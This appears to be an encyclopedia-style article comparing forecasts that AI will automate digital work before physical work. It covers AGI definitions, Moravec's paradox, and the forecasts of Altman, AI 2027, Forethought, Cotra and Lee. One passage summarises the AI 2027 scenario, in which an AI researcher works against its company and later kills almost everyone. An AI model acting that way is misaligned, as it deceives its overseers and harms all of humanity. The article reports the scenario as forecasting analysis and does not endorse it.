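# Forecasts that AGI will master digital work first and the physical world later

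## What the digital and physical stages mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match people across a wide range of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only translates. Some forecasts of AGI give a single year, but many are staged forecasts, which set out a sequence with a date or a condition for each step. In these, AI first takes over work in software, research and offices, and later runs robots and factories. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a 2025 newsletter article, describes a staged forecast by OpenAI's chief executive, in which agents that do cognitive work come first, then systems that produce new insights, then robots that act in the physical world.

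In the digital stage, AI does work that needs only a computer, with little or no human help. In the physical stage, AI uses robots and other machines to do physical work, also with little or no human help.

Most jobs mix digital and physical work. An engineer who looks after the pumps in a chemical plant, for example, reads the vibration logs at her desk, works out which bearing is wearing, writes the maintenance plan, orders the part and books the shutdown. Then, in a cramped bay on the plant floor, she isolates and drains the pump, frees a seized bolt, lifts the new unit into place and lines up the shaft by feel. If software could do the desk work unaided, the digital stage would have reached her job, but she would still be employed because the plant would need somebody to change the pump. The physical stage would reach her job only when a machine could do that too, under the same conditions.

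The line between the stages is less clear than in the example. Many jobs are done in person but require little manual dexterity. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, includes teachers and pharmacists in this group, unlike car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, whose jobs depend on dexterity. Teaching is not strictly digital work, but a lack of dexterous robots is not what keeps AI from doing it.

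### Definitions of AGI with and without physical work

OpenAI's Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition leaves open whether that work includes physical tasks such as changing a pump. Altman's *Our principles* (2026), a new statement from the company, keeps the mission of making AGI benefit humanity but does not restate the definition, so the ambiguity remains.

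Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early days and later led self-driving at Tesla, said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), that AGI originally meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at human level or better. He said the first concession people made was to drop "all the physical stuff". He guessed that only 10 to 20 per cent of the economy is pure knowledge work that someone could do from home. If that is roughly right, an AI that did all of that work and nothing else would fall well short of doing "most economically valuable work", unless "work" means only office work.

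Other definitions of AGI leave out physical abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) covers core cognitive abilities and deliberately omits motor skills and touch, because it aims to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators. It adds that the result does not directly predict automation. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) likewise bases its measure on a taxonomy of human cognition. An earlier paper, *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), describes a "Helen-Hawking" model, named after Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking, which has human-level thought but lacks human-level senses or dexterity. Such a system would satisfy these definitions, even if it could interact with the world only through a screen, keyboard and mouse.

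The Forecasting Research Institute gives the most exact wording of this kind in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of a standing panel of experts and forecasters conducted in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. In every "primarily non-physical occupation", it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The pump engineer's occupation may be excluded entirely, because it is arguably too physical to qualify. If it did qualify, only her desk work would count.

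At the other extreme, some definitions could not be met by any system without a body. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must go into an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. The question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires a system to pass a demanding conversation test and, given suitable actuators and written instructions, to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent.

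Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who tries to avoid the term AGI, proposed forecasting a "self-sufficient" AI population instead in an early-2026 post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She means AI systems together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that would let them keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died, so digital work alone could not reach this milestone.

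These differences can put forecasts years apart even when people expect the same events. For example, two forecasters might both expect software to do practically all desk work by 2030 and robots to manage most manual trades by 2040 (the dates are invented). Asked when AGI will arrive, one uses the Forecasting Research Institute's wording and answers 2030, while the other has Wozniak's kitchen or the chemical plant in mind and answers 2040.

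The title of Karpathy's interview put AGI a decade away. In *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, Miessler replied that such debates usually depend on definitions, and that his own is based on the replacement of human knowledge workers, which is what worries him. By that definition, he saw no reason to abandon his forecast of AGI within a few years.

Forecast dates depend on more than whether the definition of AGI includes physical work. FutureSearch, which compares how researchers' forecasts have changed, uses a definition under which AI can do "most purely cognitive labor" better, faster and more cheaply than people. Like the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, it leaves out manual work. But it is easier to meet in requiring "most" cognitive labor rather than "every occupation", and harder in requiring AI to be cheaper than people rather than allowing "up to five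 times the cost", so even these two dates are not directly comparable. FutureSearch concedes that attributing its definition to some of the researchers is a stretch. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* also notes that one person often uses different definitions at different times, so a forecast can change even when the forecaster's view of the world has not.

Agreement about the term "AGI" can also hide a real disagreement about what AI will do. Cotra wrote her post after the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was basically AGI. She disagreed but didn't much care to argue about it. She was more interested in the fact that many people who say AGI has already arrived would, she suspected, find her own forecast absurd. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. A forecaster's date for AGI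 is therefore of little use for comparison unless we also know which tasks they expect machines to do and when.

### Moravec's paradox

The idea that desk work is easier to automate than manual work predates the current forecasts. Its standard statement comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which Narayanan (2026) quotes at length in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Moravec observed that programmers could fairly easily get a computer to match an adult on an intelligence test or at checkers, but that a one-year-old's ability to see and move about was very hard, perhaps impossible, to reproduce. Similarly, Erdil points out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which few people can do in their heads, but could not match people at marking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

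Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Seeing, grasping and walking rely on what he called a billion years of experience, encoded in large and highly evolved parts of the brain. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not yet good at it, so it feels hard, while they take for granted the older skills at which they all excel. In a 1997 passage that *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces, he compared human abilities to a landscape and computing power to water slowly rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memory are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks.

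In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec predicted that computer power would grow a thousandfold over the following decade, making possible machines with the senses and motor skill of a reptile. Such machines, he thought, could do in the physical world what personal computers do with data. But in *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he wrote that computers had exceeded the early forecasts, while robotics had failed almost completely to meet its own.

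Erdil thinks a skill's age alone cannot explain the pattern, since basic communication is also an old skill and computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that the skill must have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, so that selection kept improving it. This also explains why the pattern feels paradoxical. Where selection has been strong, nearly everyone performs about equally well, and people tend to call such tasks easy. Erdil describes his account as speculative.

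Narayanan, a computer scientist, rejects Moravec's paradox almost entirely. He argues that nobody has tested it, and that a test would need a fair sample of tasks. In his view, researchers ignore the thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs, so the remaining tasks are bound to show an inverse relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines. He also points out that the reasoning programs Moravec admired worked only in narrow domains with fixed rules, and that computer vision, once a favourite example of a hard problem, improved abruptly around 2012 and 2013.

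The sampling argument weakens the paradox as a general law more than it weakens staged forecasts. These forecasts concern work that people already do for pay, which excludes most tasks that are too hard for both people and machines, and they require only the narrower claim that AI will master computer work before manual work. The example of vision is a stronger objection to them, because it shows that a skill can stay hard for machines for decades and then become easy within a couple of years. The paradox might therefore predict the order of the stages correctly but not the length of the gap between them.

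Economists can build the paradox into a model as an assumption. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) divides all the tasks in an economy into cognitive and physical ones and writes the amount of any task that gets done as

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power devoted to the task, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. Say that α is 10 for writing the maintenance plan and 10,000 for changing the pump. A hundred units of computing then add ten units of planning but only a hundredth of a unit of pump-changing. In the model α settles at a modest finite value for cognitive tasks, at a much larger one for physical tasks, and at infinity for some of the physical ones, where no amount of computing replaces a person. That last assumption is a strong one. Human brains and muscles do these jobs on a limited supply of energy, so the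 physical limits to which the paper appeals cannot rule the jobs out for every possible machine, though they may well do so for the robots that anyone knows how to build.

### Demonstration, product and use at scale

Even a forecaster who states exactly which tasks AI will do may not make clear whether "do" means a demonstration, a product, or use at scale. In a demonstration, a robot might change one pump, once, on film, in a bay that its makers prepared. A product is a robot that a plant can buy at an acceptable price and leave to work unsupervised on any of its pumps, including one with a seized bolt. Use at scale begins when thousands of plants have such robots and the demand for maintenance engineers changes.

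Self-driving cars show how many years can separate a first demonstration from widespread deployment. Karpathy dates the first demonstrations to the 1980s, citing a truck that drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. Around 2014 he took a faultless ride through Palo Alto in a car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project, and thought the technology was very close. In October 2025 he still called the deployments minimal and uneconomical, and said that staff in remote centres were helping the cars more than passengers might expect.

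He explains the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has reached the first nine, 99 per cent is the second and 99.9 per cent is the third. Each nine takes about as much work as the one before. In his five years at Tesla, the team achieved two or three. Small failure rates add up in jobs with many steps. If a robot completes each of ten steps 90 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, it finishes the whole job on about 35 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step, it finishes on 99 per cent of them.

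Patel objected that much of the time spent on self-driving cars went into basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models now have from the start. Karpathy was not sure how much of this the newer models really provide, but he agreed that anything digital is vastly easier to change and spread than anything that touches the physical world. That is a reason to expect AI to move from demonstration to wide use faster in the digital stage.

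Digital work also has a gap between demonstrations, such as passing a management exam, and real use, though it is shorter than for physical work. Wiblin (2026) counts the difference between clean tests and messy real work among the biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The experiments he reviews include a real café and shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

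Definitions of AGI differ in how far physical automation must have progressed. Metaculus accepts a single demonstration for the Ferrari model. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a product that is on sale and costs no more than a set amount. Cotra's milestone requires deployment. If AI could run the whole chain from mine to data centre but people still built and repaired the power stations, her AI population would not yet be self-sufficient. A forecaster who expects robots to "do physical work" by some year could mean any of these, and a single demonstration might come decades before the deployment Cotra describes.

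A forecast that moves from the digital stage to the physical one depends on software mastering computer work first and on that skill carrying over to robots with hands. It also depends on how much people can do under AI direction until those robots are plentiful, how fast factories can build them, whether robots can take over building more robots, and how long sites, customers and regulators take to accept them.

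## The main staged forecasts and their dates

### Altman's three years

Altman gave each stage a year in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog essay. He wrote that 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", that 2026 "will likely" bring systems that can work out novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

Altman is less confident about each successive year. He reports the agents as a fact, calls the insights likely, and says only that the robots may arrive in 2027, so he would not strictly be wrong if they didn't. It is also unclear what would count as their arrival. Factory robots were already doing real-world tasks decades before 2025, so he must mean something more general, but he does not say how many tasks the new robots will do, how reliably, or at what price. A robot filmed changing one pump might count, and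 so might one that any chemical plant can buy. He also does not say whether the 2027 robots depend on the 2026 insights.

Later in the essay, Altman describes a further step but gives no date. People might have to make the first million humanoids (roughly human-shaped robots meant to use places and tools built for people) "the old-fashioned way". If those robots can then run the whole supply chain, from digging up minerals to driving trucks and operating factories, they can build more robots, as well as chip factories and data centres. This scenario is conditional, but he also writes that robots able to build other robots "aren't that far off". He expects intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s.

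Nvidia, which makes chips for training and running AI, has a similar sequence but gives no dates, so its forecast can be wrong only about the order. At the CES trade show in January 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a progression from perception AI, which recognises images and speech, to generative AI, then agentic AI, and then physical AI, the company's term for AI that operates robots and vehicles.

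### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, gives a much more detailed sequence. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, often month by month, and has two endings.

Almost everything before the endings happens in the digital stage. Coding agents improve through 2025 and 2026, and OpenBrain uses them to speed up its own research. This starts an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that makes AI better. By September 2027 the company has a superhuman AI researcher called Agent-4. A month later, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024. OpenBrain's safety team suspects Agent-4 is working against the company, and a committee votes on whether to keep using it.

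In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. By mid-2028 a successor, Agent-5, is far beyond the best people in every field, and a robot economy begins to grow only after that. The United States and China each fear the other's new weapons, so both set up special economic zones where AI acts as the central planner and governments waive the usual bureaucratic rules. Displaced workers build the factories while Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones are producing robots in large numbers by the end of 2028. By late 2029 only a few niche industries still sell anything to the robot economy, and people realise they are obsolete. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In this scenario, an economy that hardly needs human labour arrives about a year and a half after superintelligent AI.

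In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to stop and reassess. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, rebuilds its AI in a form that people can monitor, and reaches superintelligence in April 2028. The robot build-up starts slightly earlier, in February, when OpenBrain begins buying and converting car factories. By then its AI is already better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. In May the new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most kinds of movement, and one of them passes Wozniak's coffee test, but there are too few to take everybody's job, and the Pentagon gets priority. Robots become commonplace in 2029.

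It is roughly right to say that the robots in *AI 2027* come after superintelligence, though in one ending the factories start two months before it. In that ending AI designs the robots at superhuman speed, but buying and assembling equipment and making and moving the machines take longer. Kokotajlo and colleagues also assume that the AI has plenty of robots to learn from, writing in a marginal note that by 2027 several companies, such as Tesla, have already produced large fleets that supply far more data than robot designers have ever had. If the robot industry had not grown that much on its own by then, the later steps would presumably take longer.

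The scenario describes all this in the present tense, which makes it sound more certain than its writers are. They call it their best guess and say they aim for predictive accuracy, but they also describe much of it as guesswork. Their forecast up to the end of 2026 relies heavily on extrapolated trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They consider everything after that much less grounded, because the effects of AI on the world start to compound in 2027. Every chapter about the robot economy falls in this later period.

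In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has an even chance of happening. When an event might come soon but might also take decades, the most likely year can fall well before the median. May 2028 is therefore not necessarily the date by which these forecasters gave dexterous robots an even chance.

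### Forethought's order without dates

Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (May 2025) covers the physical stage in more depth than either of these, but gives no calendar dates. An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more and better factories and robots. Forethought expects this loop to start after the intelligence explosion has started, and to run more slowly at first.

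The physical stage begins with AI-directed labour, in which an AI system instructs and coordinates people doing physical work. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that the AI can watch and advise them as they work. This does not require better robots, so it could begin as soon as AI's cognitive skills are good enough, though Forethought expects the pace to depend partly on regulation and people's willingness to adapt.

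AI-directed human labour eventually reaches a limit, because people can only work so efficiently. Demand for physical work beyond that limit then funds the development of robots. Robots take over gradually, with people keeping the tasks at which they have the greatest advantage, until robots outperform the best manual workers at every task. At that point factories can run without people and make more robots as well as other goods. Forethought imagines many kinds of machine, spread across a set of factories, that can together produce all the machines in those factories, though few of the robots could copy themselves individually.

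Nanotechnology comes last. Large machines will eventually reach a physical limit on how fast they can build things. Small objects are generally quicker to make, as the rapid multiplication of bacteria suggests, so designers would have a reason to keep shrinking the machines until very small ones could build a wide range of structures.

Forethought estimates how fast these stages proceed but not when they start. It measures speed by robot doubling time, which is how long the number of robots and other machines that do physical work takes to double. It tentatively estimates that this takes about a year at the beginning and days or weeks at the limit. To get a date, a reader has to supply the year in which AI becomes able to do the cognitive work.

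Forethought writes in one heading that the industrial explosion "will start after the intelligence explosion", but adds "likely" in the sentence below it. It calls the piece a rough research note and has less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions. It also allows that people may choose not to fully automate physical labour, in which case the sequence would stop partway.

*AI 2027* compresses the first two of these stages. People with phones and glasses build the factories in 2028, and by the end of 2029 the robots hardly need human help.

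### Cotra's six milestones

Most of these forecasts don't specify how much of the work AI must do before a stage counts as reached. In a 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra addressed this by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it, or all the AI, suddenly disappeared.

In every major sector today, output would fall to zero without people. Tractors and harvesters, for example, would stand still without farmers. Cotra calls the point at which machines can first produce something by themselves, however little, *adequacy*. *Parity* comes when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. At *supremacy*, removing the people would raise output, because dealing with them reduces output by more than they contribute. Chess has already reached this stage, since a person who teams up with a chess program can do no better than defer to it on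 every move.

A hypothetical factory makes 100 chips an hour with both its staff and its AI. If it could make two an hour without the staff, it would have reached adequacy. If it could make 40 without the staff but only 30 without the AI, it would be past parity, and if it could make 105 without the staff, it would have reached supremacy. In the parity case, losing the staff cuts output by 60 per cent and losing the AI cuts it by 70 per cent. These losses add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines make each other more productive. Parity cannot come before adequacy, because as long as losing the staff means losing all the output, losing the AI cannot be worse.

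Cotra applies the three thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI research means developing better AI systems, and nearly all of that work happens at a computer. AI production covers everything needed to make and run those systems, including chip factories, the companies that equip them, and power stations. The difference between the two sectors' dates is therefore a fairly direct estimate of the lag between the digital and physical stages.

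She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy. She expects it to get there within a couple of years and would not be totally shocked if it already had. Parity might take another couple of years after that, and supremacy one more. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post about progress in software engineering, gives her median dates as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. By her definitions, production adequacy must come before production parity, and production supremacy after it.

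Her medians for parity in the two sectors are about two and a half years apart, and much of that gap is the time from parity to supremacy in research. She expects that process to produce AI that can learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and the control of robots, from far less data than today's systems need. She thinks the remaining work is then mainly to deploy the AI widely and manufacture enough actuators, the motors, grippers and other parts with which a machine acts on the world. If research supremacy came around early 2031, her forecast would leave only about a year and a half for this before production parity.

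The software-engineering post also gives its own median forecasts of early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for a milestone similar to Cotra's production parity, but somewhat harder because it includes fighting wars. The medians are nearly four years apart, but the post warns that few people have seriously analysed the industrial explosion.

The post also points out that subtracting one median from another usually overstates the typical delay, because each step has some chance of taking a very long time and these chances accumulate. Suppose the digital stage will arrive in 2, 3 or 10 years, each equally likely, and the physical stage will follow 1, 2 or 9 years later, also equally likely and independent of the first wait. The median wait for the digital stage is 3 years, and the median of the nine possible totals is 11. Subtracting 3 from 11 gives a delay of 8 years, but the median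 delay is 2.

My figures exaggerate the effect, but it can be large in real forecasts too. In the same post, the median dates for research parity and for AI that outperforms top experts at all remote work are about 3.5 years apart, but the estimated median delay between them is about 1.75 years if research parity comes before 2035. Cotra's lag of two and a half years may also correspond to a shorter typical delay.

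### Self-sufficient AI in ten years or fifty

Cotra's other forecast is for a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep going without people. In January 2026, she wrote that one "might" exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. To illustrate the ten-year claim, she imagined a plague killing all humans in early 2036, and thought the AI population could probably carry on for centuries.

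This milestone is close to adequacy in AI production, so her mid-2032 median for production parity implies an even earlier median for self-sufficiency. "More likely than not within ten years" is consistent with that, but puts her view more cautiously.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, disagreed with Cotra on Twitter, and Asterisk magazine then interviewed them together in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median was 50 years, and he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen. Cotra puts the chance above 50 per cent within ten years.

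Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces, and that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first prototype with all the relevant human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. That would leave about 30 of his 50 years for the prototype, so his long forecast seems to depend mostly on how far he thinks today's robots are from matching the human body, especially in their hands and durability.

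Cotra thinks robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies do. If she is right, the bodies already in production would become far more useful after a large advance in AI. For her ten-year figure, she assumes that companies automate the physical and digital parts of AI production in parallel and that AI becomes much more intelligent overall.

She also counts a route that does not depend on humanoids, in which superintelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee's doubts about robot hands and elbow motors do not apply to this route, but he replies that such a technology might need a different paradigm that takes decades to develop, even with very capable AI. They therefore disagree partly about how fast intelligence alone can produce new technology, which better data on robots would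 not settle.

Lee said he would change his mind if the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, rose rapidly while costs fell and repairs became easier. Cotra said she would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

### A plan and a slower scenario

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is a recommendation, not a revised forecast with a later date. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls it a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its only prediction about superintelligence is that it would have arrived in 2030 without such action.

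The plan still assumes an enormous physical build-out, even though governments negotiate severe limits on robot production. AI Futures Project's economic model has the world economy growing roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 per cent a year. Most of this growth comes before superintelligence, which arrives only in 2040, whereas in *AI 2027* the robot economy grows mainly after superintelligence. The same forecasters evidently think that AI well short of superintelligence could drive an industrial boom if governments held back the digital stage and allowed some of the physical one.

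The order is looser still in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a slower scenario posted on the forum LessWrong. Between 2028 and 2030, household robots become about as reliable and widely adopted as Waymo's driverless cars were in 2025. Robots start to do basic physical service jobs between 2030 and 2032. AI does not surpass the best human programmers until 2032, so these robots come from ordinary commercial progress made before the digital stage is complete.

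If AI takes a long time to master digital work, it may master physical work soon afterward or at the same time, according to a general argument in the discussion under *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. If AI improves very fast, software will outperform top experts before anyone has had time to build many robots. If it improves slowly, factories will have years to produce robots, and AI still within the human range could run them well enough to be useful.

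### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | Digital steps | Physical steps | Strength of the claim | What must happen before the physical stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Agents in 2025; novel insights in 2026 | Robots doing real-world tasks in 2027; robots building robots, undated | "Has seen", "will likely", then "may" | Not stated; the later loop needs about a million humanoids that can run a supply chain |
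| Nvidia | Perception, generative and agentic AI, undated | Physical AI, undated | An order only | Not stated |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher in September 2027; superintelligence in 2028 | Robot economy from 2028; robots commonplace, or people obsolete, in 2029 | Best guess at one path; medians later than the scenario's dates | AI at or near superintelligence, special economic zones, existing robot fleets |
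| Forethought | Intelligence explosion, undated | AI-directed labour, autonomous robot factories, nanotechnology, all undated | Rough research note | AI good enough to direct workers, then demand beyond what people can supply |
| Planned Obsolescence (Cotra) | Research parity in early 2030; supremacy within about another year | Production parity in mid-2032 | Medians and rough guesses | AI that learns physical skills from little data, wide deployment, enough actuators |
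| *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* | Research parity in early 2031 | Parity in production and war in late 2034 | Medians, described as unstable | Many robots or a radically new technology |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | AI able to direct a whole society, undated | Self-sufficient AI in about 50 years | Under 10% within 20 years; 10–20% never | Robots with human abilities that are cheap, durable and easy to repair |
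| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | Superhuman programmer in 2032 | Early household robots in 2028–2030; basic service jobs in 2030–2032 | One scenario | Commercial progress in robotics |
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 | World economy grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, with limits on robots | A recommendation | An agreement between governments |

Most of the forecasts with short gaps assume that very capable AI will itself shorten the physical stage by designing the robots, directing the workers and managing the suppliers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) partly supports this. It warns decision-makers against assuming that AI will take as long to go from invention to wide use as past technologies did, since capable systems might help to deploy themselves. Lee's forecast of a long gap instead assumes that practical barriers will keep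 physical projects slow however capable the software becomes.

The forecasts also use different milestones, so Altman's 2027 and Lee's fifty years could both be right. Altman's date is only for the arrival of robots, Cotra's is for robots that can keep a whole industry going, and Lee's is for robots that can do so cheaply enough to replace people everywhere.

### The gap between two Metaculus questions

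Metaculus asks forecasters about two AI milestones, one with a physical task and one without, so the gap between the two forecast dates gives a crowd estimate of the lag. The milestone without a physical task is "weakly general AI". It requires a single system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by text. The same system must also work out what the pronouns refer to in deliberately ambiguous sentences, do well in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

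The question about the "first general AI system" includes the two-hour conversation test, exam questions from a wide range of subjects, programming problems like those in job interviews, and the Ferrari model task, which is the only one that involves robotics.

In late July 2026 the median forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one, a gap of four years and two months. In August 2025 the gap had been about five years and three months. These gaps may not measure how far forecasters expect robots to lag behind software, so the narrowing may not mean that they now expect a shorter lag.

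That reading has several problems. Some of the gap comes from the much harder conversation test that the stronger system must also pass, rather than from robotics. The gap is also a difference between two medians, which tends to exceed the median delay, and the two questions don't have exactly the same forecasters. The gap could have narrowed because the later date moved closer or because the earlier one moved back. Each month without a qualifying "weakly general" system rules out another early date, which can push the earlier median back even if no one has changed their mind about robots.

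These problems mostly make the gap look longer than the lag forecasters have in mind, but the Ferrari test makes it look shorter. A single demonstration is enough to pass the test, and a robot that passed in 2032 could still be many years from changing pumps in thousands of chemical plants.

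## Why digital work should come first, and whether the skill carries over to robots

Moravec thought abstract work would be easier for machines than seeing and moving, because those two abilities had been evolving for far longer. Forethought also expects digital work to come first, but for more practical reasons that would hold even if Narayanan is right that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox.

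AI research, the digital work that matters most to these forecasts, covers a fairly narrow range of tasks. A researcher at an AI company writes code, starts a training run, reads the results and decides what to try next, nearly all of it with a keyboard and a screen. Physical work is more varied, ranging from drilling rock to drawing blood. This difference is a good reason to expect AI to automate its own research before it automates factories. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to master every office job before any manual one, because digital work as a whole is varied too (tax advice has little in common with film editing).

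Digital work also produces more data. Forethought mentions documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings. The engineer at the chemical plant writes her maintenance plan in a file that could later help train a model, but nothing records how hard she pulled to free the seized bolt or how she knew it was about to come loose. To collect that data, a company would have to put sensors on her hands or have her work through a robot, and pay for every hour.

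Digital tasks are also easier to repeat than physical ones. A program that fails can run again a minute later from the same starting point, on a thousand computers at once. If a robot shears a rusted bolt, somebody has to drill it out before the next attempt, and the next bolt will have rusted differently.

Forethought also argues that AI can be scaled up and improved faster than robots. Once a company has trained a powerful AI system, it can run millions of copies in parallel, whereas even a perfect humanoid design would need years of manufacturing to reach those numbers. Forethought estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double in efficiency, though that range is little more than a guess. On those figures, after four years a dollar would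 buy about 64 times as much effective AI computing (4 times from chips and 16 from algorithms), while robot technology would be between 2 and 16 times as efficient.

These arguments don't establish how long the gap will last. That depends partly on how much anyone spends to close it, since companies can pay for physical data if they think it is worth the money, and good simulators remove some of the difficulty.

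### Machines that did physical work early

Machines were doing some kinds of physical work decades before software could write a passable letter, so a forecast that they would master every digital task before any physical one would have been wrong. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, mostly single-purpose units that do jobs such as spray-painting cars or assembling circuit boards. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of installations worldwide, according to the Fortune article *The jagged frontier gets a body* (Asséo and Candelon, 2026). Camera drones hover without a pilot's help, four-legged robots have begun to inspect oil refineries, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several big cities.

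Most of these machines work in places that people have arranged for them. On a car line, each body arrives in the same position and the arm repeats the same path. Asséo calls welding a car body to a fraction of a millimetre a solved problem, while clearing a cluttered kitchen table remains a research challenge. Driverless taxis are harder to reconcile with the digital-first view, because nobody arranges the traffic. But a taxi only has to drive, which mostly means avoiding contact, while changing a pump requires contact throughout.

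In her conversation with Lee, Cotra pointed out that digital automation also began with specialised machines. Programmers automated arithmetic, chess and certain kinds of search one at a time, with a separate program for each. Much later, training on a broad range of text produced models that could write code, hold a conversation and answer history questions, roughly all at once. She expects physical work to follow this pattern. Specialised machines have been taking over the easier tasks since the 1700s, and general-purpose robots would take over most of the rest at around the same time.

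This version of the digital-first order holds despite counterexamples such as the early success of welding arms, because general-purpose software arrived before general-purpose robots. The staged forecasts also depend on this version, since a robot economy that runs without people must handle jobs for which nobody has built a special machine.

Lee is less sure that general-purpose robots will be worth having. For most tasks, he said, a simpler robot is already cheaper, more durable and easier to repair than a humanoid, and it can do 90 per cent of the task if a person sets the box of parts down next to it. If he is right, robots could automate much of physical work without becoming general-purpose, and people would keep the parts that are awkward to automate.

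Asséo expects robots to take on physical work in the most predictable places first. They would start in factories, then move to warehouses, then to shops and hospitals, and last to homes, because no two homes are alike. He and Candelon estimate that robots will handle parts on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and give general help at home within 10 to 15. Asséo has an interest in short timelines, because he invests in physical AI and helps to sell robots in Europe for AGIBOT, a company named in the article. The order seems sensible if "factory" means an assembly line, but other parts of a factory, such as the cramped bay with the seized bolt, are closer to homes in how unpredictable they are for a robot.

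Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, similarly expects robots in daily life in 5 to 10 years, according to Rachman and colleagues. He said that two years earlier he would have answered maybe ten years, and three years earlier, probably not in his lifetime. The change may reflect real progress in the laboratory, but it also shows that even people close to the work can revise their estimates sharply in a short time.

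### How engineers teach a robot to move

Many current attempts to build a general-purpose robot use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Gemini Robotics 1.5, a model of this kind that reasons about the task before it outputs movements and was trained on data from robots with different bodies.

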